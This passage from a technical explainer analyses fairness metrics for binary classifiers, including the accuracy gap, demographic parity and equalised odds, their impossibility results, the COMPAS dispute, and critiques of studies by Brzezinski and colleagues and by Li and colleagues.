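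Majumdar and colleagues responded with a new metric, Overall Performance Equality. For each group, it adds up the missed positives, false positives, false negatives and missed negatives, and divides the total by twice the size of the group. It then takes the difference between groups. But missed positives and false negatives are the same cases, as are missed negatives and false positives, so the total counts every error twice. Dividing by twice the group size cancels the double counting, so the new metric equals the absolute accuracy gap.

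It therefore has the weaknesses of the accuracy gap. It detected the one-class model only because men and women had different base rates, and it would also have been zero if 14% of each group had had bangs. It gives a very favourable value of 0.08 points to one of the researchers' own models, which is 91.6% accurate for both sexes. That model finds 79.6% of the women with bangs and 66.7% of the men with bangs, so its equalised odds difference is 0.13. It predicts bangs for 23.1% of women and 13.2% of men. The model is far more useful than the baseline, but its near-zero value does not reflect either of these differences.

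### A limit on the accuracy gap

Most models satisfy equalised odds only approximately, and their gaps then have two parts. Let T and F again be the gaps in true and false positive rate. Let p be the mean of the two base rates, and let TPR, FPR and TNR be the means of the two groups' rates. Then for any binary classifier:

selection-rate gap = pT + (1 − p)F + (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR)

accuracy gap = pT − (1 − p)F + (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − TNR)

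The terms in T and F are the same as when base rates are equal. When equalised odds holds, only the last term in each equation remains.

The limit that Zhao and colleagues set on the accuracy gap, Theorem 3.3 of *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, has an extra term when base rates differ:

size of accuracy gap ≤ base-rate gap × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × equalised odds difference

Here FPR and FNR are the rates for all groups combined. Zhao and colleagues call FPR + FNR the balanced error rate, though other writers use that term for half the sum. The theorem shows that a small equalised odds difference limits the accuracy gap if the model makes few errors or the base rates are close. If the model makes many errors and the base rates are far apart, the limit is too high to be useful.

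For the model that rejects everyone, the limit is 0.4 × 1, which is exactly its accuracy gap. For the bank's model it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points, twice the actual gap, because the limit adds the two error rates while the exact formula subtracts one from the other. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model satisfying equalised odds is equally accurate for both groups if its false positive and false negative rates are equal to each other, even if it makes errors.

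Their experiments used Adult, a dataset of US census records in which 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. Three of the methods they tested had a small equalised odds difference between men and women, but two of these, LAFTR and CFAIR-EO, still had an accuracy gap of about 12 points. With a base-rate gap of about 20 points, the formula gives an accuracy gap of this size when the false negative rate is about 60 points higher than the false positive rate, as in a model that misses most high earners but rarely classifies low earners as high earners.

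The remaining method, CFAIR, gives errors on high earners as much total weight in training as errors on low earners, who are far more numerous. At its strongest setting, the accuracy gap fell almost to zero, but the overall error rate rose.

### Which conditions can hold together

The selection-rate equation also shows that a model can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity only if (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) is zero. This requires either equal base rates or a true positive rate equal to the false positive rate. Bargh and colleagues prove this result and illustrate it with a bank that preselects some of 8,000 mortgage applicants for a full review. A third of the 6,000 older workers and a tenth of the 2,000 younger ones would repay on time.

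- If the bank preselects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, both conditions hold. But applicants who would repay are no more likely to go forward than those who would default, so the bank might as well draw lots.
- If it preselects 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups, equalised odds holds, but the selection rates are 43% for older workers and 34% for younger ones.
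- If it keeps the true positive rate at 70% but requires a selection rate of 30% in both groups, it must preselect 10% of the older defaulters and 26% of the younger ones.

The graph of true and false positive rates described earlier shows the conflict. When base rates differ, the groups' lines of equal selection rate have different slopes and cross only once, on the diagonal where the true and false positive rates are equal and selection is random.

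Even the lottery leaves an accuracy gap, with correct decisions for about 57% of the older applicants and 66% of the younger ones. It rejects most people, which is correct more often in a group where most would default. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy equalised odds, demographic parity and equal accuracy together only if it is no better than a fair coin. Under equalised odds, equal selection rates require TPR = FPR and equal accuracy requires TPR = TNR, so every rate must be one half.

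In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined all 35 ways of combining three out of seven fairness conditions and found that only five are possible. They treat the two halves of equalised odds as separate conditions. One possible set combines these halves with equal accuracy, and another combines them with demographic parity. The second set is possible only in a weak sense, since only random selection satisfies it. It counts as possible because their criterion is that the cells of the confusion matrix can take a range of values, and a lottery can select any share of people.

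Matsui Smola and Smola prove a broader result for risk scores. If base rates differ, no two of independence, separation and sufficiency can hold together for a useful, imperfect score:

- Independence and separation together leave a score with no information about the outcome, for the same reason as in the mortgage example.
- Separation and sufficiency together require a perfect score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a well-known version of this in 2016.
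- Independence and sufficiency can't hold together at all. Under sufficiency, a score implies the same probability of a positive outcome in either group, and the average of these probabilities within a group must equal its base rate. Under independence, the two averages would have to be equal, but the base rates are not.

These results concern exact equality, which real models rarely achieve. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a more practical limit for approximate fairness. For binary predictions, the absolute demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference must add up to at least the base-rate gap times TPR − FPR, where TPR and FPR can be taken from either group. The bank's model is exactly at this minimum, with an absolute demographic parity difference of 0.24 and an equalised odds difference of 0.

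### What the conditions cost in error

When base rates differ, even the best possible model must make some errors to satisfy demographic parity. *FairSplit* (2026) restates a result by Zhao and Gordon: the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity difference. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.2 and equal selection rates, the error rates must add up to at least 0.4. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, prove that a model can reach this minimum.

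The common selection rate determines how errors are split between the groups. If the bank has perfect information and approves 60% of each group, it makes no mistakes in group 0 and is wrong about 40% of group 1. If it approves 20% of each group, all the errors are in group 0. At 40%, the error rate is 20% in both groups, as in the last row of the earlier table. So enforcing demographic parity on a perfect model can create an accuracy gap of up to 40 points or no gap at all, even though the demographic parity difference is zero in every case.

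Equalised odds has no such minimum, since a perfect model satisfies it. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer separation when base rates differ. Enforcing equalised odds reduces accuracy when one group is harder to predict than the other. Suppose the best available model has true positive and true negative rates of 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in the other. The simplest way to equalise them is to reverse one in eight decisions at random in the first group. This lowers both of that group's rates, and therefore its accuracy, to 0.8 without improving predictions for the other group.

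Matsui Smola and Smola found the same pattern in real data. They tested three datasets, each with ten random splits into training and test data, and measured predictive quality as TPR − FPR. In all 30 cases, exact equalised odds lowered predictive quality only for the group that was easier to predict.

### COMPAS

The best-known dispute over these conditions concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The error rates in the next table come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, and the other rates are calculated from its data. A positive prediction is a medium or high risk score, and a positive outcome is a recorded new offence within two years.

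| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% | −3.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |

(The gaps use unrounded rates.)

An auditor who compared only accuracy would find a gap of about three percentage points. Checking equalised odds would give a very different result, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score.

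For COMPAS, the gap in true positive rate is 0.197 and the gap in false positive rate is 0.214. Half their difference, u, is −0.008, and half their sum, v, is 0.206. The sizes of u and v add up to the equalised odds difference of 0.214, and v makes up about 96% of it. COMPAS separates people who reoffend from people who don't about equally well in both groups, with a balanced accuracy of 63.6% for Black defendants and 64.4% for white defendants. But it gives Black defendants higher risk scores whether or not they go on to reoffend, much as the two driving examiners differed in strictness despite being equally accurate.

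In the equation for the selection-rate gap, differences in error rates account for 20.6 of the 24.0 points, and the difference in base rates accounts for only 3.4. But the equation takes the error rates as given, and COMPAS's defenders argue that the error rates differ because the base rates do.

The developer, Northpointe, defended the score on the grounds of equal accuracy and predictive parity. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* sets out this defence and "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) shows mathematically that if an instrument has equal positive predictive values for groups that reoffend at different rates, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across those groups. Chouldechova calls the differences that ProPublica found "a direct consequence" of applying an instrument free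 from predictive bias to such groups.

Using the same cut-off for everyone explains the pattern in the table. Suppose a given score means the same risk for everyone, and a larger share of Black defendants have high scores. A larger share of Black defendants then tends to fall above the cut-off, both among those who will reoffend and among those who won't, so their true and false positive rates are both higher.

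But the theorem does not determine how large the differences must be. At these base rates, equal positive predictive values require only that the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate be 1.63 times as high for white defendants as for Black ones. Many pairs of error rates satisfy this. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes how to choose, among classifiers that satisfy predictive parity, the one that departs least from equalised odds. The chosen classifier's accuracy was often close to that of the most accurate classifier.

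The conflict between equalised odds and demographic parity explains even less of the disparity. By Matsui Smola and Smola's limit, the two metrics must add up to at least about 0.035 for a score as informative as COMPAS, but for COMPAS they add up to 0.45.

Reducing that total would mean giving up some predictive parity. Suppose COMPAS had the same error rates for both groups, set at the average of the current rates. The selection-rate gap would fall from 24 points to 3.4, and the accuracy gap from 3.2 points to 0.4. But 66% of Black defendants with a medium or high score would reoffend, compared with 54% of white defendants with such a score. A judge who took these scores to mean the same risk in both groups would be too harsh on white defendants.

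ProPublica's data also contain an error that affects some of these figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error substantially changes the base rates and predictive values but has little effect on the false positive rate, the false negative rate or overall accuracy. Because u and v depend only on error rates, they are more reliable than the split between error rates and base rates.

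### Whether the base-rate part is unfair

Demographic parity measures all of the dependence of predictions on the sensitive attribute, while equalised odds excludes the part that comes from differences in base rates between groups. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether that part is unfair.

Yeom and Tschantz trace the disagreement to different assumptions about the labels. They distinguish the outcome that matters, such as whether someone commits another crime, from the outcome in the data, such as whether the police arrest that person again. One view, which they call "We're All Equal", assumes that the groups do not differ in the outcome that matters, so any difference in recorded base rates is an error in the data and any selection-rate gap is unjustified. The opposite view, "What You See Is What You Get", assumes that the records are accurate, so a selection-rate gap is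 justified up to the size of the base-rate gap. They prove that a model satisfying equalised odds always stays within that limit if the records are accurate. If the records are inaccurate, the model's selection-rate gap can exceed the true difference between the groups.

In criminal justice, a difference in recorded base rates may not reflect a difference in behaviour. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but the police record reoffending for 50% of one and 40% of the other. A model satisfies equalised odds if, measured against those records, it has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 for both groups. It still labels 50% of the first group and 46% of the second as dangerous, a gap that no difference in behaviour justifies.

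The case for accepting base-rate differences is strongest when the outcome is easy to measure and the groups actually differ. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where equal selection rates for men and women could make a model too inaccurate to be useful. Removing a real difference from the predictions makes them wrong for some people. The law can also restrict attempts to remove a gap. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in scores.

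Even when records are accurate, a real difference in base rates may result from past injustice. Bargh and colleagues suggest addressing the causes of such differences in society, because no adjustment to a useful model can satisfy both conditions while the differences persist. They also note that demographic parity remains common partly because it requires no true labels, which public bodies often lack. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a check equivalent to demographic parity for algorithms that select people for investigation. Bargh and colleagues warn that an algorithm can pass this check with unequal error rates or fail it with equal ones.

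Yeom and Tschantz consider both extreme views unrealistic and propose intermediate ones, in which part of the recorded difference is real. The acceptable selection-rate gap then lies between zero and the recorded base-rate gap. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, that means between 0 and 12 percentage points, but the actual gap is 24. By this standard, the score exaggerates the difference between the groups even if every record is correct. Defenders of COMPAS can reply that the standard is wrong, because applying a single cut-off to a well-calibrated score can produce a gap this large. Yeom and Tschantz agree that it can, but see this as a reason not to rely on calibration as a test of fairness.

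## Every possible confusion matrix, counted

The examples so far show what each metric can miss, but a few hand-picked cases are a poor guide to how a metric behaves in general. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) instead generated every possible pair of confusion matrices for a hypothetical dataset of 56 people in two groups. Each pair consists of eight whole numbers, four per group, that add up to 56, which gives 553,270,671 pairs.

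For each pair they calculated six metrics: the accuracy gap, the demographic parity difference, the equal opportunity difference, and the gaps in false positive rate, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct). They then plotted how often each value occurs as the proportion of positives and the relative sizes of the two groups change. The technique comes from *On the Dynamics of Classification Measures for Imbalanced and Streaming Data* (Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to eight performance measures for single classifiers, including accuracy.

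### A count small enough to do by hand

Suppose there are only four people, two in each group, and one person in each group is truly positive. A model can treat a group in four ways:

| Who the model predicts positive | Accuracy | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the positive person | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both people | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
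| Nobody | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Only the negative person | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two groups give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The next table shows how many of the 16 produce each value of each gap.

| Gap between groups | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
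| False positive rate | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The gap in true positive rate can only be −1, 0 or 1, because each group has only one positive person, whom the model classifies correctly or incorrectly. The gap in positive predictive value is undefined whenever the model predicts no positives in one of the groups.

The full count works the same way, but it also covers groups of different sizes and datasets in which one group has most or all of the positives. Counted this way, even a dataset of four people has 330 possible pairs of matrices.

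### The properties of the six metrics

Brzezinski and colleagues checked each metric for eight properties. A metric is immune to class imbalance if its distribution doesn't change with the share of positives in the dataset, and immune to the group ratio if its distribution doesn't change with the relative size of the groups. It has stable resolution if it can always take many different values. The probability of perfect fairness, meaning a gap of exactly zero, is stable if it is about the same at every class and group ratio. The symmetry properties are about whether a metric treats the two groups, or the two classes, alike.

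The six metrics fall into three pairs with identical results:

| Property | Gaps in accuracy and selection rate | Gaps in true and false positive rate | Gaps in positive and negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune to class imbalance | No | No | No |
| Immune to group ratio | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Stable resolution | Yes | No | No |
| Distribution always symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
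| Same distribution if the classes swap sizes | Yes | No | No |
| Same distribution if the groups swap sizes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stable chance of perfect fairness | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Only if a group is empty | If a group is very small or the relevant class is rare | If a group is very small |

The main result is that class imbalance affects equal opportunity and positive predictive parity more than it affects equal accuracy. Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gap and the demographic parity difference are the most reliable metrics for imbalanced datasets. They advise against relying on equal opportunity when positives are rare, or on the gap in false positive rate when negatives are rare. They would use the two predictive values mainly when classes and groups are fairly balanced.

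### Why rare positives affect some metrics more

Accuracy and selection rate are fractions of the whole group, so in a group of 28 people each can take 29 values, however many have positive labels. The true positive rate is a fraction of only the people with positive labels, so it can take 15 values if there are 14 of them but only two if there is one.

The next table gives direct counts for two groups of 28. It compares a balanced dataset with one that has only two positives, the most extreme imbalance that Brzezinski and colleagues plotted.

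| Gap | Exactly zero, 28 positives | Undefined, 28 positives | Exactly zero, 2 positives | Undefined, 2 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.2% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Selection rate | 4.2% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| True positive rate | 2.2% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.7% | 1.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% |

With two positives, 60% of the possible matrices have both in the same group, so the other group has no true positive rate. In the remaining 40%, each group has one positive, as in the four-person example. The equal opportunity difference is zero in half of these matrices and −1 or 1 in the other half.

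Of the 7,834 matrices with two positives, 2,213 satisfy predictive parity. However, in all but 28 of these, every positive prediction is wrong in both groups, so positive predictive value is zero for both.

The distribution of the equal opportunity difference depends on the number of positives, not their share. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset of 56 may exaggerate how often undefined values and perfect fairness occur, but maintain that the properties in their table hold at any size. That is doubtful for the equal opportunity difference. If 1% of 100,000 people in each group are positive, the true positive rate can take 1,001 values, and the difference between groups has almost the same distribution as it would if half were positive.

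The spread of the accuracy gap, by contrast, still depends on the base rate in a large dataset. If the groups have equal base rates and all matrices are equally likely, its standard deviation is about 0.29 when half of each group is positive and approaches 0.41 as positives become rare. The 2019 study found a related change in accuracy itself, whose distribution is triangular when classes are balanced and flattens as they become unbalanced. So in a large dataset the equal opportunity difference is more stable than the accuracy gap, the reverse of the study's main result.

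### Six classifiers on census data

Brzezinski and colleagues also tested whether the pattern appears in trained models. They used the Adult census data, with high income as the positive outcome and sex as the sensitive attribute, and drew samples of 1,100 people. In one series they varied the share of high earners in 15 steps from 1% to 99%, with equal numbers of men and women. In the other they varied the share of women over the same range and kept high earners at 50%. The sampling gave men and women the same base rate every time. With 10% high earners, for example, a sample had 55 high earners and 495 low earners of each sex. (The paper's own example of this case gives the counts for a sample with 10% women instead.)

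They used six common types of classifier with default settings and repeated each test 50 times, training on a random two thirds of the sample and testing on the rest. The accuracy gap and the demographic parity difference were the most stable across the range. The equal opportunity difference became erratic when high earners were rare, and the gap in false positive rate when low earners were rare. The gaps in predictive value were even more erratic. Changing the share of women had little effect on any of the metrics.

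This agrees with the count, but the classifiers were close to useless at the extremes. The table shows the average true positive rate of five of the six classifiers. The study's supplement doesn't report performance for the sixth, a small neural network.

| Classifier | 1% high earners | 10% high earners | 50% high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
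| k-nearest neighbours | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Decision tree | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

At 1%, the k-nearest neighbours model classified everyone as a low earner. Naive Bayes found most of the high earners but also mislabelled about 70% of low earners.

Because both sexes have the same base rate in these samples, a model that predicts a low income for everyone always has an accuracy gap and a demographic parity difference of zero. Much of the stability at this end of the range comes from such models. The equal opportunity difference is erratic because a test set with 1% high earners contains only about four of them. If two are women, identifying one more of them correctly raises the true positive rate for women by 50 percentage points.

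Stability is useful for comparing datasets, but a metric can also be stable because it barely responds to anything. When positives are rare, even a large gap in true positive rate hardly changes accuracy, as the earlier screening test showed. Recommending the accuracy gap for such data because its distribution is smooth would have discouraged an auditor from using the metric that revealed the problem.

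### Treating all matrices as equally likely

The percentages in the count depend on the assumption that every confusion matrix is equally likely. The average classifier then has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 50%, no better than a coin toss. Its performance in one group is also unrelated to its performance in the other, whereas a real model usually applies much the same rule to both. The typical gap between groups is therefore unrealistically large. With many positives in each group, the equal opportunity difference would average 33 percentage points in size, compared with 20 for COMPAS.

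Brzezinski and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" but argue that any alternative would require more assumptions. They add that what counts as a good enough classifier varies between applications, and that even a good one can make mostly wrong predictions for a while if the data suddenly change. They suggest that later studies could give matrices different probabilities.

Some of the findings hold without the assumption. Whatever the model, a group with one positive person has only two possible true positive rates, and a group with none has no true positive rate. But an auditor can't use the count to work out how often a real model will have a gap of exactly zero.

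*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) fixes each group's base rate and the largest gap a practitioner would tolerate, then maps which error rates are feasible. The bank from the previous section, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.2, can satisfy equalised odds and equal accuracy exactly only if its true positive and true negative rates are identical. If it tolerates gaps of 5 percentage points in accuracy and in both error rates, the two rates, averaged over the groups, can differ by up to 25 points, which allows about 44% of all combinations of the two rates. Like the count of matrices, this figure doesn't measure how easily a bank could train a model with one of those combinations, so Bell and colleagues also searched for such models on five real datasets, and found them.

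### Accuracy is not a form of independence

Brzezinski and colleagues chose two metrics for each of the three families of fairness conditions. They put equal accuracy under independence, next to demographic parity, although equal accuracy belongs to none of the three. The survey they cite for the families, *Fairness in Machine Learning* by Caton and Haas (2020), wrongly lists it under separation. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) puts it outside all three, and *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* by Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) also mentions it separately, as a comparison of "unconditional errors".

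The classification doesn't affect the calculations, but it makes the accuracy gap and the demographic parity difference look more alike than they are. Their identical distributions have the same effect. These arise because each pair of matrices has exactly one partner in which the model's predictions are reversed for everyone who is truly negative. The reversal swaps true negatives and false positives, so each group's selection rate in the partner equals its accuracy in the original. Across all pairs, the two metrics therefore take each value equally often.

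For any particular model, however, the two metrics can be very different. Model 1 in the earlier lending example had an accuracy gap of 20 points and no selection-rate gap. The other model in that example approves 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 regardless of whether they would repay, so it has a selection-rate gap of 20 points and no accuracy gap. Even in the four-person example, each metric is zero in six of the 16 combinations, but both are zero in only four. In the other two combinations where the accuracy gap is zero, the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. This is the most extreme prediction dependence possible, and an auditor would miss it if they read the shared column in the properties table as meaning the metrics are interchangeable and checked only the accuracy gap.

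The study also leaves out equalised odds as a single score, because it examines the gaps in true and false positive rate separately, but the same enumeration can be used to calculate it. For two groups of 28, the equalised odds difference is exactly zero in 0.07% of matrices when half the people are positive, and in 0.7% when only two are. It is much less likely than the equal opportunity difference to be zero by chance, because both gaps must be zero, but it is undefined just as often, in 60% of matrices with two positives. In just over half of the rest it equals its maximum of 1, usually because the model correctly classifies the only positive person in one group and misclassifies the only one in the other.

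## Experiments that create each kind of difference separately

A count of all possible confusion matrices treats every failure as equally likely, but trained models often fail in particular ways, such as performing badly for a group with little training data. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) built datasets designed to cause one kind of group difference at a time, trained models on them and recorded how fairness metrics responded. They call uneven performance across groups Type I bias, as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes with women. Type II bias is dependence between predictions and the attribute, as when a bank's model approves more men.

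### Two definitions that overlap

Let d be a performance metric, which compares predictions with true labels, and let M be the set of all such metrics. A model has Type I bias if, for at least one metric in M and one pair of groups a and a′,

|d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) − d(Ŷ, Y | A = a′)| > 0

It has Type II bias if, for at least one pair of groups,

|P(Ŷ | A = a) − P(Ŷ | A = a′)| > 0

Type II bias is therefore the same as prediction dependence. Type I bias is broader than an accuracy gap, because M also includes the true positive rate, the false positive rate, positive predictive value and many other metrics. A model is free of Type I bias only if the groups match on every metric in M.

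Li and colleagues class equalised odds, equal opportunity and equal accuracy under Type I bias, and demographic parity under Type II. Their definitions don't support their claim that the two biases are "unrelated phenomena". If base rates are equal, a model without Type I bias satisfies equalised odds and therefore demographic parity, so it has no Type II bias either. This means Type II bias can occur alone only when base rates differ, as with the infallible optician.

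An accuracy gap and a selection-rate gap, however, can each occur without the other at any base rate the groups share. Most of the experiments measure these narrower quantities.

### The audit of 415 papers

Li and colleagues searched four machine learning conferences for papers published before February 2025 with "bias" or "fair" in the title, then followed citations to find others. They classified each paper by its problem statement and its method of evaluation. Type I bias was the subject of 253 papers. Another 246 dealt with Type II bias where the attribute was known and labelled, and 38 with Type II bias where it was unlabelled or unknown. There were also 25 surveys. (These figures add up to more than 415 because some papers address both biases.)

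A comparison of 11 papers shows that researchers use the same words for different problems. "Dataset bias" means Type I bias in two of the papers and Type II bias in two others. Researchers also cite the wrong problem as their motivation. Some who try to remove dependence on a sensitive attribute point to uneven error rates in face recognition, while some who work on those error rates cite models that associate facial attributes with sex.

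In the audit, Li and colleagues also criticise researchers who set out to reduce dependence but measure gaps in true and false positive rates. They object that these gaps ignore the association between label and attribute in the training data, and can't show whether a model has strengthened or weakened that association. The objection is only partly right because, by the earlier algebra, the two gaps together miss just the part of the dependence that comes from differences in base rates.

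Li and colleagues give examples of each kind of confusion but don't count how many of the 415 papers contain it, so their audit doesn't show how common each kind is.

### A synthetic accuracy gap

In the synthetic experiments, each case has one useful feature and a group label, and the classifier is a single-layer network. All the study's results are averages over ten runs.

To create an accuracy gap, Li and colleagues made one group 99 times as large as the other in the training data. In the majority, the feature clustered around −1 and 1, so a cut-off at 0 separated negatives from positives. The minority's clusters were one unit lower, so that group needed a lower cut-off. The model learned the majority's cut-off and ignored the group label. On a test set with equal numbers of people from each group, its accuracy was 100% for the majority and 65.3% for the minority, and its selection rate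 was 33.3% for both.

These results fit a test set in which one third of the majority and two thirds of the minority are truly positive. In such a test set, the true positive rate is 1 for the majority and about 0.5 for the minority, and the false positive rate is zero for both, so the equalised odds difference is about 0.5. The paper's formula gives both groups the same proportion of positives, but the majority's selection rate would then be 67%, which does not match the results.

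The selection rates are equal only because positives are twice as common in the minority group's test data, which offsets the model's failure to find half of them. If half of each group were positive, the same model would select 50% of the majority and 25% of the minority. A model's predictions can still depend on the group when it ignores the group label, because the groups can differ in the features it uses.

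Predictive parity holds in this test because every positive prediction is correct in both groups. An auditor who relied on it would miss the 35-point accuracy gap. If the groups had equal base rates, predictive parity could not hold alongside both an accuracy gap and equal selection rates.

### A synthetic selection-rate gap

To create dependence, Li and colleagues trained a model on two groups of equal size, one 99% negative and the other 99% positive. The model learned to use the group label and applied a stricter cut-off to the mostly negative group. They then tested it on data in which half of each group was positive. Accuracy was 85.98% for the group that was mostly negative in training and 85.97% for the other, while the selection rates were 35.9% and 64.6%.

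Since both base rates are one half, these figures imply true positive rates of about 0.72 and 1.00 and false positive rates of about 0 and 0.29. The equalised odds difference is 0.29, which equals the sum of the accuracy gap and the selection-rate gap, as the identity requires. The model has no accuracy gap, but it has both Type I and Type II bias by Li and colleagues' own definition, because the true positive rate is one of their performance metrics. They present it as having only Type II bias.

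The demographic parity difference also depends on the test set. If the test data had kept the 99% pattern of the training data, the same model, with the same error rates, would be about 99.7% accurate for both groups and would select 0.7% of one and 99.3% of the other. The demographic parity difference would rise from 0.29 to 0.99, while the equalised odds difference would stay at 0.29. Testing on data without the pattern separates the dependence on group that the model adds from the dependence already in the labels.

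### Census records

Li and colleagues repeated the two tests on the Adult census data, with a small neural network that predicts high income. To cause an accuracy gap, they started with equal numbers of high and low earners of each sex, then reduced the sample of only one sex. The smaller sample stayed half high earners and half low, so income remained unrelated to sex.

Accuracy for the sex with the smaller sample fell as the sample shrank, especially when very few people were left. Accuracy for the other sex did not change. But even when the training data were fully balanced, accuracy was 85.2% for women and 78.4% for men. Li and colleagues suggest that some groups are inherently harder to classify.

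The plots show changes from this starting point, which makes the trend clear but hides a problem with using the accuracy gap as a metric. In the series with fewer women, women's accuracy had to fall by 6.8 points before it dropped below men's. Until then, the accuracy gap shrank even though the model was getting worse for women.

To make predictions depend on sex, the researchers built one training set in which all the women were high earners and all the men low earners, and another with the reverse pattern. They then added varying numbers of people who broke the pattern. Conditional entropy, H(Y|A), measures the pattern's strength as the uncertainty about income that remains once a person's sex is known. It is zero when sex determines income. On a balanced test set, the gap between the selection rates for men and women widened as this entropy fell.

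The size of this effect is uncertain because the training and test data overlap. Adult contains only 1,769 high-earning women, and all of them must be in both the balanced test set of 7,076 people and the training set of 3,538 in which every woman is a high earner.

The experiment with unequal samples measures only accuracy, and the one with the income pattern measures only selection rates, so neither shows whether the gap it didn't measure stayed constant.

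### Photographs and the responses of the metrics

In the broadest comparison of metrics, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, to predict whether people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, were blond. Sex was the sensitive attribute. They varied the number of men in the training data to create an accuracy gap. To create dependence, they started with 89,754 images in which sex fully determined whether someone was blond, then added varying numbers of exceptions. The test set for dependence had 720 images, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women.

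The next table combines these results with those from the synthetic tests. The accuracy and selection-rate gaps in the synthetic columns come from the paper, and the other values in those columns are calculated from them. "Rises" means that the metric increased as Li and colleagues strengthened the bias. A dash marks a combination that they don't discuss. The table omits signs.

| Metric | Synthetic, accuracy gap only | Synthetic, selection-rate gap only | CelebA, fewer men (Type I) | CelebA, hair colour tied to sex (Type II) |
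|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 0.35 | 0.00 | Rises | Near zero at the strongest setting |
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 0.29 | – | Rises |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.50 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.50 | 0.28 | Rises | – |
| Average odds difference | 0.25 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.25 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0 | 0.23 | – | – |
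| Distance correlation, mutual information and bias amplification | – | – | – | Rises |
| Divergence between score distributions, and representation-level bias | – | – | Rises | Rises |

Distance correlation and mutual information are general measures of statistical association. Bias amplification compares the association in a model's predictions with the one in its training data. Representation-level bias is computed from the model's internal representation rather than its final predictions. Li and colleagues list the two metrics in the last row as suitable for both biases.

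If Type I bias means an accuracy gap, the synthetic columns contradict classifying equalised odds and equal opportunity as Type I metrics, because both respond clearly when the only gap is in selection rates. The earlier algebra gives an average odds difference of zero for an isolated accuracy gap at a base rate of one half. In the synthetic test of an isolated accuracy gap, it is 0.25 because the groups have different base rates, neither of them one half.

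The accuracy gap moves the wrong way in the last column, approaching zero as the link between hair colour and sex becomes complete. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may be making arbitrary predictions. A simpler explanation is that it has learned to recognise sex instead of hair colour. If it classified every woman as blond and every man as not blond, it would be correct for half of each sex on the balanced test set. The accuracy gap would then be zero, while the demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference would both be 1. Random guessing would also give equal accuracy, but both of those differences would be low.

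Li and colleagues also measured accuracy on the 360 test images that break the training pattern, such as those of blond men if most blond people in the training data are women. Researchers often use this kind of accuracy to study dependence, and on a balanced test set it does measure it. The accuracy on images that fit the pattern, minus the accuracy on images that break it, is half the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rate. At a base rate of one half, that is the selection-rate gap. Since the full test set contains equally many images of both kinds:

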